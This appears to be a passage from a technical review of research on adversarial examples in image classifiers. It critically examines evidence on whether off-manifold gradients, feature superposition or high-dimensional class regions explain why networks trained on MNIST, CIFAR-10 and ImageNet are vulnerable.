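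A random perturbation would have given almost the same result. With the letter and typeface fixed, six numbers describe the FONTS transformation, while an image has 784 pixels. The part of a random perturbation perpendicular to the six corresponding directions is on average about 99.6% as long as the whole perturbation. The experiment confirms that ordinary adversarial examples are off the manifold, but it can't show that the network favours off-manifold directions.

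Stutz and colleagues searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing an image's latent code instead of its pixels. They used a separate generative model for each class, so that the decoded image should keep its true label. These examples were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed the pixels more. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

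Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. More data lowered the test error and made on-manifold attacks less successful, but hardly affected ordinary attacks. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced the test error, most clearly on FONTS, where they knew the true manifold. These results suggest that on-manifold and ordinary vulnerability are different weaknesses. The success rate is a limited measure, however, because ordinary attacks already succeeded almost every time on some networks, so it had little room to rise. On photographs of faces, they also measured the average perturbation size and reached the same conclusion.

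In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the vulnerability is on-manifold. They trained networks on ordinary PGD examples, on examples from a generative model, or on both, and measured the networks' accuracy under each attack.

| Training | MNIST, ordinary PGD | MNIST, generative attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD | CIFAR-10, generative attack |
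|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Ordinary PGD examples | 95.5% | 15.5% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Generative examples | 2.1% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Both | 95.7% | 96.0% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Training against one attack gave little protection against the other, which again suggests two separate weaknesses. Correcting the on-manifold errors on MNIST left the network completely vulnerable to ordinary attacks. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the generative attack was the more successful of the two on the standard CIFAR-10 network. But that attack limits the size of the change in the latent code, not in the pixels, so it may alter the image far more than PGD does.

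For a fairer comparison, they limited the perturbation's L2 norm and confined the attack to principal directions. A standard CIFAR-10 network was 12% accurate when the attack could use only the 500 directions of highest variance, 22% with only the 500 of lowest variance, and about 5% with all 3,072. Either set of 500 is therefore enough to fool the network on most images.

This does not establish that most of the vulnerability is on-manifold. The top 500 directions far outnumber the manifold's estimated dimensions, and they include some of the intermediate directions where CIFAR-10 gradients concentrate. Even a random set of 500 directions contains 16% of the gradient's squared length on average, so an attack confined to it needs a perturbation about 2.5 times as long as an unrestricted attack does. If perturbations were limited to a length of 0.5, as in the paper's adversarial training,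 the confined attack would succeed, to first order, on any image within 0.2 of the boundary. The average distance to the boundary was only about 0.1 for Li and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 networks.

Xiao and colleagues also report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% for an adversarially trained network attacked in 1,000 directions. They take this as evidence that on-manifold attacks are stronger, but in their text, the lower accuracy is for the low-variance directions, which would mean that off-manifold attacks are stronger.

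One reply to these results is that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* reports that confining adversarial examples to the manifold removed 90% of adversarial errors. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true class boundary and resembled errors on difficult test images. A person may also hesitate over an 8 that has lost its tail. On this view, off-manifold sensitivity is not necessary for errors in general, but it may be necessary for most of the surprising ones, where the image looks unchanged. The spheres are still an exception, but they are an artificial dataset.

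### Does accuracy itself push the gradient off the manifold?

An off-manifold gradient might also be a harmless consequence of learning the task well. Stutz, Hein and Schiele argue in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that a well-trained network has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold. If the loss is constant there, its derivative along every tangent direction is zero, so any remaining gradient is normal to the manifold. An accurate network would then have an off-manifold loss gradient whether or not it was robust.

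The proof needs the loss to be exactly constant, and a small loss is not enough. When a two-class network is confident, its loss gradient is tiny, but the tangent and normal parts have shrunk by the same factor, so if the score's gradient is half on-manifold, the loss gradient is too. On the artificial digits of Bordt and colleagues, adversarial training more than doubled the fraction of the gradient in the tangent space, so a good fit to the data does not determine where the gradient points.

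### What a clean removal would hold fixed

If off-manifold gradients cause vulnerability, removing them should move the boundary away. The available interventions change several other things at once.

| Intervention | What else changes | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Removing faint directions from training images and adding noise | gradient length, accuracy, features used | increases moderately |
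| Penalising the gradient's direction | length of the on-manifold part | increases little |
| Adversarial training | gradient length, accuracy, features used, curvature | increases most |

TRADES gave greater robustness than the method it was compared with, even though its off-manifold share was larger, so the share alone does not determine robustness. The regression over eight ImageNet networks cannot separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its length. Adversarial training also changes how the classes are arranged around each image. Paiton and colleagues found that it made the wrong classes near an image more evenly mixed for every CIFAR-10 class except birds and ships, and that these nearby classes were less closely related in meaning to the correct one.

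If removing off-manifold gradients left a network partly vulnerable, that would not rule them out as a cause. Crawford and colleagues found evidence of at least two separate weaknesses, so removing the cause of one could leave the network vulnerable through the other.

A clean intervention would change the length of the gradient's off-manifold part while keeping each image's score and the on-manifold part fixed. This is possible when the manifold is known. Let π(x) be the point on the manifold nearest to x, and replace the trained score f with

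f_s(x) = f(π(x)) + s[f(x) − f(π(x))].

On the manifold, π(x) = x, so the second term is zero and changing s affects neither the images' scores nor the network's accuracy. The off-manifold part of the gradient scales with s. Setting s = 1 gives the original network, s = 0 removes the off-manifold part, and values above 1 enlarge it, much as the edits of Tanay and colleagues do.

In the earlier example, the image has a score of 1, an on-manifold gradient of length 1 and an off-manifold gradient of length 9.5, so the first-order distance to the boundary is 0.10. This distance should rise to 0.73 at s = 0.1 and to 1 at s = 0. If the measured distances follow this curve, the off-manifold part brought the boundary close. If they stay near 0.10, the network must have other adversarial examples that the first-order estimate misses.

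The measurement would need strong attacks that compute gradients through π, since gradient masking could otherwise produce the same curve. It would also need a comparison with shrinking the response along the same number of random directions, because any network is harder to fool when an attacker can't use most of the pixel space. The comparison would show whether shrinking the response along off-manifold directions improves robustness more than doing so along random ones, or improves it equally with less loss of accuracy.

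The experiment is feasible on FONTS and the artificial digits because their manifolds are known. It is harder on photographs, which vary at least a little in nearly every direction. Projecting photographs onto any estimated manifold changes them and removes faint features that help predict the label, so the scores do not stay fixed.

Another test could vary gradient alignment through training. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* adds a loss term that aligns input gradients with the tangent space of an image decoder, to test whether aligned gradients help an attacker reconstruct private training images. A coefficient β sets the term's strength. Networks trained this way at several values of β could also show how alignment affects the distance to the decision boundary, provided the comparison accounts for differences in accuracy and gradient length.

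Other measures of gradient geometry cannot replace such a test. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) measured how well gradients at successive PGD steps agree, and found higher initial agreement in the less robust of two adversarially trained networks. Agreement between steps does not measure the gradient's direction relative to the data manifold.

Even if removing off-manifold gradients made a classifier robust, that would identify only the immediate cause of its vulnerability. Something else must cause training to produce these gradients, and two recent accounts treat that as the root cause.

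### Features that share directions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that adversarial vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also activates others slightly. This interference is usually small because an ordinary input contains few features at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their combined interference activates a feature that is absent from the input.

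Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

When features rarely occur together, the network can represent more of them with little interference on typical inputs. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition in 30 networks by changing how often each feature was present. They then perturbed the inputs by 10% of the average input norm to increase the reconstruction error. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, although it dipped when features occupied opposite ends of the same direction. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. In one pair of networks, the adversarially trained network had about half the average interference of the other.

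The intervention on superposition does not fully isolate its effect, because changing how often features occur also changes the data. Still, the two sets of experiments agree and are good evidence of a causal link in these small networks.

In ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness, but they could neither vary superposition nor measure it directly. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features. For a given number of active features, the reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Adversarial training might instead discard faint features, which would make the activations simpler even if the remaining features overlapped just as much.

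They also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, an unmodified image activated 126 features on average, an image attacked with PGD activated 351, and one attacked with the fast gradient sign method activated 128. The PGD result fits the account, but a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might need more features to describe any unusual activation, whether or not interference caused it.

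Gorton and Lewis do not measure off-manifold gradients, but their model implies them in one sense. Suppose the 100 features have unit vectors pointing in random directions in the 20-dimensional hidden space, so that the squared dot product of two such vectors is 1/20 on average. At an input that contains only feature 1, the gradient of output 1 has a component of 1 along that feature, and the squares of its other 99 components add up to about 4.95. So about 83% of the gradient's squared length lies along features absent from the input. Changing the input along all of those features makes it unlike the sparse inputs in the data.

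PCA would not detect this, because all 100 features vary equally and the data have no low-variance directions. Superposition can therefore explain gradients that are off-manifold relative to the individual input, but by itself it does not explain why image classifiers' gradients avoid the highest-variance directions of CIFAR-10. If the account is right, superposition causes the off-manifold gradient and makes the network vulnerable through it.

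### Class regions that fill pixel space

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that adversarial examples exist because this set extends in far more directions than the set of images a person would put in the class. A set that fills most of pixel space comes close to every image, including images of other classes.

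They measure dimension mainly with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions of a sample. It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and D if the variance is the same in every direction. For natural CIFAR-10 images of one class it is about 10. For the perceptual manifolds of a standard network it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are about 20 for natural images and over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50. CLIP gave similarly high values, even when the "class" was a string of random letters.

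Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower participation ratios and perceptual manifolds farther from random starting points. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust without a much lower dimension.

The researchers sampled the set by following the gradient from random noise until the network was confident, and these measurements depend heavily on that method. Pure noise has nearly the same variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. The ratio stays high if a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, because the samples remain almost pure noise, but it can fall if the network needs a large change, because the samples can then move towards a common pattern. The method therefore produces part of the correlation between dimension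 and distance, which weakens that correlation as evidence for the theory.

The set of images where a network's confidence exceeds 90% has all 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or standard. Confidence changes continuously with the image, so if it exceeds 90% at one image, it also does at every image close enough to it. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions, not how many dimensions the set has.

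Salvatore and colleagues also derive the expected squared distance from a random point to a d-dimensional ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10, it falls from about 500 to about 50 as d increases to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual attack limit of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of at most 1.74. The ellipsoid model gives the right trend but places the boundary much too far away to explain adversarial examples.

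The theory predicts off-manifold adversarial examples, as Salvatore and colleagues note, although it also allows on-manifold ones. If another class's region surrounds an image in nearly all directions, the shortest route to that region will probably lie mostly off the manifold, because most directions do. This predicts an on-manifold share near chance, but not the lower-than-chance share in the top 300 directions of CIFAR-10 or the concentration of gradients in directions of intermediate variance.

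None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have a lower dimension, so adversarial training could have reduced the dimension and increased robustness independently. A direct test would reduce the dimension by some other method and check whether the boundary moves away from real images.
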